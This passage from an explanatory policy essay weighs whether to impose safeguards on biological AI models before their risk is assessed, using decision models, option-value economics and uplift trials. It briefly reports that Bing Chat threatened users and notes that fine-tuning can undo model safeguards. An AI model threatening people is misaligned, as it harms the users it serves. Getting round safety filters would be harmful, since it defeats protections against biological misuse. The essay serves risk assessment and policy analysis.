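The surveys may also miss some safeguards. For the later one, a language model read most of the papers, and people then checked every entry that recorded a safeguard. This check would catch safeguards recorded by mistake more readily than missed ones. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

### Skewed evidence

The AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if governments waited, the evidence that reached them would be a biased sample. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can train a model to stop insulting a group of people and confirm that it has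 stopped, but subtler prejudice in its word associations persists and gets less attention.

Unprecedented harms are especially hard to assess because they leave no record until the first one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. They also distrust industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 contributors of papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also say that five of the seventeen scholars who wrote the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had company affiliations that the article didn't list. A later note acknowledged such affiliations without naming them.

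Requiring strong evidence before acting can also prevent that evidence from being produced. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email may be shown to a jury. A company with no duty to document risks therefore has a reason not to look for them. If a government won't impose that duty until it sees evidence of risk, it may never see any. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would help governments get this evidence, including registering advanced models, reporting on risk assessments and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

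But nobody can tell how large the risk is just from knowing that the evidence is skewed, and the bias may not all run in one direction. Anthropic has published alarming findings about the use of its own models. Researchers who study biological risk have funders too, and Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, paid for both of Epoch AI's surveys. Peppin and colleagues, including Casper, judged that existing studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative. Casper's two positions are compatible, since poor evidence is a good reason to collect better evidence. But it is a much weaker reason to restrict a particular model.

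### Process rules, substantive rules and managed access

Casper and colleagues largely accept this and build their proposal around it. They define substantive regulation as limits on what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation as limits on how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for postponing substantive regulation. But they think it is an argument for adopting process regulation, which would improve that understanding.

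That concession puts them closer to the moderate supporters of assess-first than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both camps want companies to test and disclose now, and both can accept that some prohibitions should wait.

Process rules still place a burden on developers. Casper and colleagues respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That doesn't help universities, which produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. Hanke and colleagues, who favour reviewing risky models before training, worry that a poorly chosen trigger for review would slow down harmless projects. Slow or inconsistent reviews could also push work towards places with poor oversight. So even process rules require some idea of which models are risky enough to cover.

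Managed access can be a substantive rule or a process rule, depending on what it requires. If a funder told the phage laboratory to host its model and admit only approved users, the rule would be substantive, because the laboratory could no longer post its weights. It would be a process rule if the model were already running on the laboratory's servers and the funder asked only for a record of who used it, much as a bank has to identify its customers but can still offer them its ordinary services.

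*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from banking in this way, proposing three tiers of user checks modelled on the rules against money laundering. It favours checking users because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter on a model's outputs will miss new threats. The lightest version of such a check is close to a process rule when the model is hosted, but it requires a ban on open release when developers would otherwise give the model away. The concession therefore covers compulsory managed access in the most disputed cases. It doesn't cover a laboratory that decides to vet its own users, because nobody has regulated that laboratory.

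*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. NTI describes the scheme as giving only validated users access to the models that contribute to biosecurity risks. Access would be tiered by each tool's risk level, according to *AIxBio*, NTI's notice for an event about the framework. Somebody must judge a tool's risk before assigning it a tier, so the scheme relies on at least a rough assessment.

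### A release that nobody can undo

A restriction on releasing model weights has to come before the release, because the weights can't be recalled afterwards. Governments can usually impose other restrictions later, which is why postponing them seems cautious. If the phage laboratory withholds its model and the tests find nothing, it can still post the weights after a delay of a few months. But it can't undo the release if it posts them first and the tests then find something frightening.

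Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Users can also restore filtered abilities through further training, so an assessment at release has to cover what people might later turn the model into. Bengio and colleagues otherwise avoid recommendations, but they write that developers who want to avoid catastrophic harm should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks.

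Delay can have permanent effects too. If a patient dies of a resistant infection while the phage model sits on a private server, that death is as irreversible as a release of the weights. Open weights also let poorly funded groups adapt models they could never afford to train, and let hospitals keep sensitive data on their own machines. These are good reasons to reject the view that withholding the weights does no harm, but they count less against a short delay than an indefinite one, particularly if the laboratory lets clinicians use the model in the meantime. Weighing the losses from delay against those from release requires calculation.

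A second reply is that one group's restraint achieves little if somebody else releases an equivalent. Bengio and colleagues found that the best open-weight general-purpose models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. The open models also have weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to dangerous biological questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of the questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

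Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also warns that general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. They may even help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. If so, holding back the phage model would protect people only temporarily, but the delay would still have some value if vaccine developers and DNA suppliers used it to improve their defences.

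### Safeguards take time to build

If work on a safeguard starts only after convincing evidence of risk appears, the safeguard will be ready in time only if it can be built before the first serious misuse. A filter on a hosted chatbot may be quick enough to build, but other measures take much longer. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies could make some improvements to the security of their model weights fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

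Passing a law can also take a long time. During the dispute over SB 1047, a writer for Transformer imagined a government that waited until a model crossed a danger line and then needed 24 months to legislate. If testers took another six months to establish that the model had crossed it, the law would come two and a half years after the capability. NTI's *Risky Business* raises a similar worry that officials who look only at training compute may overlook biological tools until the risk is already apparent.

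University groups have their own deadlines for adding safeguards. The phage laboratory has already missed the one for filtering its data. It may also have missed the chance to request money in its grant application for running a server and checking users. Hanke and colleagues want reviews to begin at the funding stage partly for this reason. Adding controls to a finished model costs more, and by then the researchers are under pressure to publish.

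Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Guerra opposes waiting, and on this view people should build defences before a threshold is crossed, though supporters of assessing first might take the remark as permission to wait. Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those of drug companies, which are often proprietary and so already restricted.

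People who build safeguards before the risk is assessed may build the wrong ones. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that we lack basic measurements of what biological models can do, how fast that is changing, and which interventions would matter if the models kept improving. The laboratory might spend its money on blocking requests about influenza, then learn that the danger was users training the model further on some other virus. People also grow used to a safeguard once it exists, and an ineffective one may survive because removing it looks reckless.

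The Transformer writer wanted a legal framework at once, but thought it premature to write particular capability thresholds and responses into law, because nobody yet knew which abilities to look for or how to test for them. The compromise was largely a process rule, which would make companies adopt a plan and keep to it without dictating what the plan should contain.

The laboratory can also reduce the risk of misdirected effort by starting with the parts of a safeguard that would be useful under many threat models. A login system, a secure server and an agreement about who may suspend an account would help whether the threat came from an amateur or a trained virologist. A filter tuned to one family of viruses depends much more on identifying the threat correctly, so there is more reason to wait for the assessment before building it.

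### Safeguards as sources of evidence

Some safeguards supply the evidence that assessors are waiting for. A laboratory that hosts its model can see what people ask for, how often, and whether anyone keeps returning to the same suspicious task, but it learns almost nothing about how the model is used if it posts the weights. These logs would help most with exposure assessment, since they show how many people attempt something worrying. They are less useful for judging whether the model would have made those people succeed.

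Cybersecurity has the best-developed example. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of attackers adopting AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, and AI companies increasingly report that attackers, some linked to states, use their models. The companies can see this because they run the models. Anthropic's reports on suspicious biological research likewise depended on its ability to read users' requests.

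Usage logs give a predictably incomplete picture of misuse. People with something to hide may avoid a service they know keeps records, so a log with few signs of misuse could mean that few people are trying or that the serious ones have gone elsewhere. Investigators can rarely say with confidence how much AI contributed to an attack. The developer also owns the log and can choose what to publish, which allows the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues complain about. They would require developers to report periodically on how people use their systems.

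Restricted access can create evidence, but it can also keep evidence from being gathered, because it shuts out independent researchers. In 2025 Hanke and colleagues tested how well the safeguards on an open-weight genome model withstood fine-tuning meant to undo them. They didn't need the developer's permission, since the weights were public. They couldn't have run the test on a hosted model that offered no fine-tuning, and the developer might have kept believing that its data filter was stronger than it was. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that outside testers often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources.

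Developers can make exceptions for researchers. OpenAI gave SecureBio early versions of its GPT-5.5 model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the separate filters on biological content switched off. This let outsiders measure the model's biological knowledge without the filters affecting the results. But the access lasted only about a week, and OpenAI decided who took part. Epoch AI uses a form of managed access for its own survey. It published the list of models but removed the details of their safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

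Hanke and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for high-risk models and data. These are closed computer systems, already common for health records, where outsiders can run their own code on sensitive material but cannot remove it, and custodians inspect all results before they leave. The phage laboratory could use one to let an independent group fine-tune its model on the genomes of human viruses. This is probably the most informative test of what a malicious user could do with the weights. Someone would have to pay for the system and staff it, and the independent group would have to trust the custodians not to hold back an embarrassing result.

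## When is it worth acting before the risk is known?

Whether the phage laboratory should wait depends on what it would lose by waiting and what everyone might lose if it doesn't wait. A simple decision model compares these losses. Suppose the laboratory can host its AI model and add or drop safeguards later. The values below are invented, and the unit of loss could be a million dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
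|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.05 |
| L | Average monthly loss if it is dangerous and has no safeguard | 100 |
| e | Share of that loss a safeguard prevents | 0.6 |
| c | Monthly cost of the safeguard, including lost research | 2 |
| b | Monthly benefit of having the model in use | 50 |
| T | Months the assessment takes | 6 |
| H | Horizon: months until the model is obsolete | 36 |

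L is an average, so an L of 100 a month could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack that does 100,000 of damage (H in the earlier formula).

### The rule for a provisional safeguard

In a month of unprotected release, the expected loss is pL, which is 5. With a safeguard, the laboratory pays c for certain, and society still bears the harm that the safeguard fails to prevent. The expected loss is then c + p(1 − e)L, which is 4. The safeguard is worth having when

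c + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > c/(eL).

Here the threshold is 2/60, or about 3.3%. The laboratory only needs to know whether the chance that its model is dangerous is above that. The benefit of release, the length of the assessment and the horizon don't affect the threshold, because the laboratory releases the model and gets the same test results either way.

The more a safeguard costs, the more likely the risk must be to justify it. A filter costing 0.2 a month would be worth switching on at a chance of one in 300, while a vetting scheme costing 20 would need a chance of one in three. The weak version of assess-first is therefore right that more burdensome safeguards need more evidence, and these thresholds make that claim precise.

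To compare whole plans, assume the assessment is free and never wrong. If the model proves safe, the laboratory drops any safeguard. If it proves dangerous, the laboratory keeps it running with the safeguard, because that loses 42 a month and withdrawing the model would lose 50. The expected loss over the last 30 months is therefore 0.05 × 42 × 30 = 63 in every plan where the laboratory assesses the model and can still act on the result.

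| Plan | Calculation at p = 5% | Loss at p = 5% | Loss at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with a safeguard, assess, then adjust | 6 × 4 + 63 | 87 | 42 |
| Host unprotected, assess, then adjust | 6 × 5 + 63 | 93 | 37 |
| Host with a safeguard for good, never assess | 36 × 4 | 144 | 101 |
| Post the weights | 36 × 5 | 180 | 72 |
| Withhold the model until assessed | 6 × 50 + 63 | 363 | 325 |

If p is 5%, the parallel approach does best. If p is 2%, which is below the threshold, releasing the model unprotected and assessing it does slightly better. These two plans differ by only 5 or 6 units at either value, whereas posting the weights when p is 5% loses 93 units more than the best plan. Whether p is 2% or 5% therefore matters little for a safeguard that imposes little burden on a hosted model.

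Withholding comes last because it gives up 50 a month to avoid an expected loss of 4. It is better than hosting with a safeguard only when b < c + p(1 − e)L. At p = 5%, L must exceed 2,400. At that level the laboratory would also withdraw a model that proved dangerous, but this changes both plans equally. With L at 100, withholding would be worse than hosting with a safeguard even if the model were certain to be dangerous. The case for withholding therefore depends on very large potential losses, and people who worry about pandemics usually argue for it on that basis.

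These results assume that the laboratory can afford to host. A group that can't must either post the weights or withhold the model. Posting loses 180. Withholding loses 300 during the assessment and another 75 on average afterwards, because the group could never release a dangerous model. Posting is better unless L exceeds about 208. Rivera's proposal that national laboratories host risky models would give such a group a far better option than either.

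### What the assessment is worth

The value of information is the improvement in results that someone can expect from learning a fact before deciding. At p = 5%, the best plan without an assessment is to keep the safeguard permanently, which loses 144. The best plan with an assessment loses 87, so the assessment is worth 57, which is the most the laboratory should pay for it.

All of that value comes from the 95% chance that the model is safe and the laboratory can drop a safeguard costing 2 a month for 30 months. If the model is dangerous, the laboratory would keep the safeguard with or without the assessment. At p = 2%, the laboratory would start without a safeguard, and the assessment is worth about 35 because it might show that one is needed.

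Delay reduces this value. At p = 5%, an assessment that took 18 months instead of 6 would be worth 34 rather than 57. One that could never separate dangerous models from safe ones would be worth nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about delay in general, that waiting has no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved. An assessment is also worthless for a laboratory's decisions about a model whose weights it has already posted.

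### When one choice can't be undone

The economics of irreversible choices under uncertainty began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity that a calculation based on averages would allow. Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using the example of a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never, but can't restore once it is developed.

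Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the present and future periods, with 1 standing for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and let θ be the unknown fact that people will learn before the future period. Developing now is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. Preserving now is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner will choose again after learning θ. An analyst who overlooks that second choice replaces the last term with max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}, as though the owner had to settle the future today. That understates the value of preserving, or at best gets it right, because choosing the better use in each case can't do worse on average than picking one use for all cases. Economists call the difference quasi-option value.

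The phage laboratory could make the same mistake. Suppose that posting the weights would bring an extra benefit of 5 a month, because other groups could adapt the model to their own bacteria. Someone working only from present averages would conclude that the laboratory should post today, because posting does 5 of expected harm and brings 5 of extra benefit, for a net loss of zero, while hosting with a safeguard loses 4.

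But the laboratory could also host the model with a safeguard for six months, then post the weights if the model proved safe. This plan loses 87, as before, and has a 95% chance of earning the extra 5 a month for the remaining 30 months, which is worth 142.5 on average. The net gain is 55.5, compared with zero for posting today. The laboratory should therefore require an extra benefit of more than 12.4 a month before posting, rather than the 1 a month that an analyst who ignored the coming results would require.

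This is an example of the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for keeping options open. As Fisher points out, the effect doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a laboratory that cares only about average outcomes should still take it into account.

Expecting to learn more about a risk doesn't always favour acting early. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a substance that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on how much people consume over two periods. Expected scientific progress favours consuming more now, since people can cut back later if the findings are bad. But it also makes future exposure vary more with the findings, and people who dislike that will want to consume less now as a margin of safety.

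In the economists' model, caution is the better choice only if people's "prudence", or how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. If their relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1. The economists call these conditions restrictive but plausible. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude that the general advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis once such other effects are included.

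Posting weights is an all-or-nothing decision, so it resembles Fisher's tract-of-land example much more than the toxic-substance one. The toxic-substance model fits better when a laboratory is deciding how many users to admit to a hosted service and the harm builds up with use. The economic case for caution about open release is therefore stronger than the case for limits on hosted access.

Money spent on precautions may also be irrecoverable. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where delay allows irreversible warming but early action may commit resources that can't be recovered. It also suggests that the irreversibility effect should not be overestimated. A study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than the ordinary value of the forests. For dual-use AI, the corresponding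 questions are how large L and b are.

### Can people learn without using the technology?

The decision model assumes that the assessment takes six months whether or not anyone uses the phage model. Two models of AI adoption lead to different advice largely because only one of them makes this assumption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. In the model, a sector should adopt once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the current probability of a disaster and the chance that the sector can't switch back.

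Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one will ever come. If μ is this probability and λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it were coming, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the economists' example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. The economists also assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the adopting sectors would be stuck. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, the best policy under these assumptions takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

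If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology calls for slower adoption in this example because its potential damage grows with its capabilities, and because faster growth makes a short delay matter less over the long run. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Private firms would still adopt too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on the market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

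The same gap between private and social costs affects the phage laboratory. If the laboratory bore the whole cost of the safeguard but only a twentieth of the harm from misuse, adding the safeguard would be in its own interest only if p exceeded about 67%, although it would be worthwhile for society if p exceeded 3.3%.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning". He contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted, so full adoption shows whether the harm is real, and nothing is learned without adoption.

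Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. Someone who can't learn from trying it shouldn't adopt it, because the expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But if adoption is reversible, people can try it for one period, find out whether it is harmful, and stop if it is. There is a 70% chance that they can safely continue and gain a further benefit of 1, worth 0.9 today if they discount the next period by a tenth. This adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43, so they should adopt it despite the expected loss in the first period. With these numbers, adoption is worthwhile unless the chance of harm exceeds about 39%.

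Gans's case is weaker, but still holds, when adoption can't be reversed. The prospect of learning by doing then makes an optimist more cautious, but a moderately pessimistic person may still adopt on a small scale to find out more. If learning happens in the lab instead, the prospect of it makes an optimist delay an irreversible adoption and never gives anyone a reason to speed up. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's article, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are already very worried.

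Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Learning by doing seems reasonable for many cyberattacks, which are frequent and often small enough to recover from. It is a terrible way to learn whether a model can help someone start a pandemic, because the evidence would come only after a pandemic had started. Assessors of biological risk have to rely on laboratory tests, or on warnings that arrive before any harm, such as suspicious requests to a hosted model.

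Those requests lend some support to Gans's argument in biology. If evidence from hosted use shortened the phage assessment from six months to three, the laboratory would learn faster by admitting users than by withholding the model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Hosting the model for forty known collaborators is closer to that than posting the weights would be.

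Acemoglu and Lensman accept much of this. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people discover misuse or learn safe practices, but leave such experiments to later research. They also note that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse, as a safeguard with a high e would.

### Where the decision model fails

The rule p > c/(eL) is less objective than it looks, because people can't agree on p. From the same evidence, a virologist may estimate it at 0.1% and a biosecurity specialist at 10%. They may also disagree about L by a factor of a thousand. With the other numbers fixed, the virologist would reject the safeguard and the specialist would accept it. They can't use the formula to settle who is right, but they can use it to find which disagreements would change the decision. For example, if a filter cost only 0.02 a month, the threshold would be 0.033%,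 below both estimates, so they would both switch it on.

Another response is to choose rules that work tolerably well whatever the probabilities are. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how a firm will learn about its technology, and supports a sandbox in which the firm may experiment freely up to a hard limit. Without the limit, a firm might stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop, and the possible losses would be unlimited.

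*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which covers learning both by doing and by waiting, finds that an adjustable cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The laboratory could apply this by admitting 40 users, then 400, then anyone, with a minimum interval between steps. Nobody would need to agree on p, but somebody would still have to set the speed. A cap also can't help with open weights, which go from no users to an unlimited number in one step.

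The assumption of a perfect assessment is wrong as well. Suppose the tests never raise false alarms but miss two thirds of dangerous models. After a clean result, p falls only from 5% to 3.4%, still just above the threshold, so the laboratory should keep the safeguard, as it would have without the assessment. Errors make it riskier to post the weights after the first six months, but they don't affect the choice between safeguarded and unprotected release during those months, because they add the same loss to both plans. How well and how quickly real tests work, and how much real safeguards cost and prevent, are empirical questions.

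The model also lets the laboratory start and stop a safeguard for nothing. Gollier and colleagues cite a similar difficulty with pollution, where a society that builds abatement equipment can't get its money back on learning that the damage is low. If the safeguard costs K to set up, the laboratory pays K for certain by acting now, but only with probability p by waiting for the results. The threshold rises to

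p > (cT + K)/(eLT + K).

With a set-up cost of K = 10, the threshold for acting is about 5.9%, so the invented laboratory, at 5%, should wait. Any set-up cost above 6.3, roughly three months of running costs, changes the answer from acting to waiting. This is a strong argument for safeguards that a laboratory can borrow or switch on, and against building an elaborate one for a risk that may vanish in six months.

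A safeguard may also outlast its purpose. If it stayed for the full three years on a model that had proved safe, the parallel plan would lose 144, as if the laboratory had never assessed the model. An 11% chance of this would be enough to make unprotected release the better plan. But unprotected release can also become permanent if users come to depend on it and resist controls after the tests find a danger. That mistake is much less likely, but in this example its larger loss, 58 a month rather than 2, outweighs the difference in likelihood. If each policy is equally likely to persist after tests show it should change, starting with the safeguard remains the better plan.

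## Can the risk be measured in time?

No existing assessment can reveal whether an AI model is dangerous, although in the decision model the phage laboratory had one that did so in six months. Nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to an attack, so assessors work in steps. They run quick tests of what the model knows and ask specialists to probe it. They may then run a controlled trial to find out whether it helps real people. Finally, they use the results to estimate how much the model changes the likelihood of harm. The later steps address the risk more directly but take longer, and the final estimate is mostly judgement.

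### Quick tests and expert probing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to every new model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Newer benchmarks have models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that need both biology and programming, such as designing DNA fragments or controlling a laboratory robot, and leading models already match or beat experts on it. Its developers also ran one physical test, in which the robot assembled DNA by following a protocol that an OpenAI model had written.

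Benchmarks don't measure how well people can use a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Most benchmarks also leave out manual work, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination.

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, ask follow-up questions and judge whether the answers would work. But specialists bring knowledge that novices lack, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. Red-teaming can show that a model could help someone who knows how to use it, but not how many people would manage to get that help.

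### What low and high scores can prove

A model must know a good deal of virology to guide a novice through making a virus, so assessors can rule out that danger if a model knows very little. But a model that knows a lot may still be useless to a novice at the bench, so a high score on a virology test doesn't establish the danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, says that a low score on some of the company's evaluations helps to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has.

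In an invented example, 5% of models are dangerous, and 99% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones score highly on a test. A low score cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to less than 0.1%, whereas a high score raises it only to about 15%. If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones score highly, a high score raises the chance only to 5.2%, so assessors learn almost nothing from it.

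Quick biology tests have largely gone through this change. They were useful while most models failed them, but OpenAI now supplements them with red-teaming, expert consultations and more expensive outside evaluations.

### What happened when novices tried

The early controlled trials of uplift were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The 2024 studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic were inconclusive, and two laboratory pilots in 2025 had only eight and ten participants. That year, Anthropic also reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean no help. These trials tested models that few people would now choose, and most could have detected only a large effect.

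Active Site's trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, was a much more serious attempt. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The organisers randomly chose who could use chatbots as well as the internet. The tasks included handling a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

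The chatbots were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with their safety filters switched off. At the start they included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was added partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 was added four days before the end. Even Claude Opus 4.1 is now more than 15 months old.

The trial found no significant uplift in completing the core steps, but the researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 40% in the chatbot group and 19% in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from about 7% of participants finishing to roughly 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size.

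The intermediate results are more informative. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the upper limit suggests that mid-2025 chatbots, in the hands of people like these, did not make success on a typical task five or ten times as likely.

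The trial's findings are limited to people like its participants, because the results depend on how well people use a model as well as how good the model is. Two fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single chatbot. Uplift could therefore rise as the public gets better at using chatbots, even if no company releases a new one.

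*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives further reason to think so. Its 57 novices used models of the same generation on computer-based problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Their accuracy was four times higher with the models, and they beat internet-only experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

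The two trials appeared in the same month and give nearly opposite impressions, largely because one ends with an on-screen answer and the other with a physical sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring separately how people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. An assessor could then see which obstacle a new model had removed.

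People disagree about which obstacle protects against misuse. Many point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes only from working in a laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The Active Site trial lends them some support. In it, 55% of the participants who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder, though Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the difficulty with DNA to the chatbots' bad advice.

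### Help compared with what?

Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Active Site compared chatbots with the 2025 internet without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares the company's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in circulation. The same model could look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but add nothing to what Kimi K3 already provides.

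Reflection's choice suits the question of marginal risk, which is what one more release would add. However, if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, nobody measures the total increase. The trial was also very limited. A few novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, relying only on the model assigned to them, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and that one participant was a large outlier, but concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it was so small that it might have missed a substantial effect, and it had no group working without a model.

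Trials with novices also don't cover everyone who might misuse a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, who mostly gain information but still lack skill, from organised groups that can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with so much, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. In METR's essay, one of the researchers on the Active Site trial expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

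This gap affects the phage laboratory directly. Most people who can use a specialised genome model are not novices, so a chatbot trial with undergraduates would provide little information about the model's risk.

### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even a perfect trial would test only part of what it takes to cause real harm. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, and let them attempt the tasks separately rather than as one project. An attacker would have to want to cause harm, obtain the laboratory and materials, combine the steps and avoid detection.

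Assessors have little choice but to fill this gap with informed guesses. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for example, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. It seems sensible that the risk would rise less than the uplift, since an attacker needs more than success in the lab. But nobody can check the estimate against a record of AI-assisted outbreaks.

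The same forecasters had expected 27% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. After they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk were notably closer together. Such agreement is useful to a regulator, but the number they agree on may still be wrong.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's safety policy had relied on capability thresholds, and the company had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had proved impossible in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

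Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to do the same.

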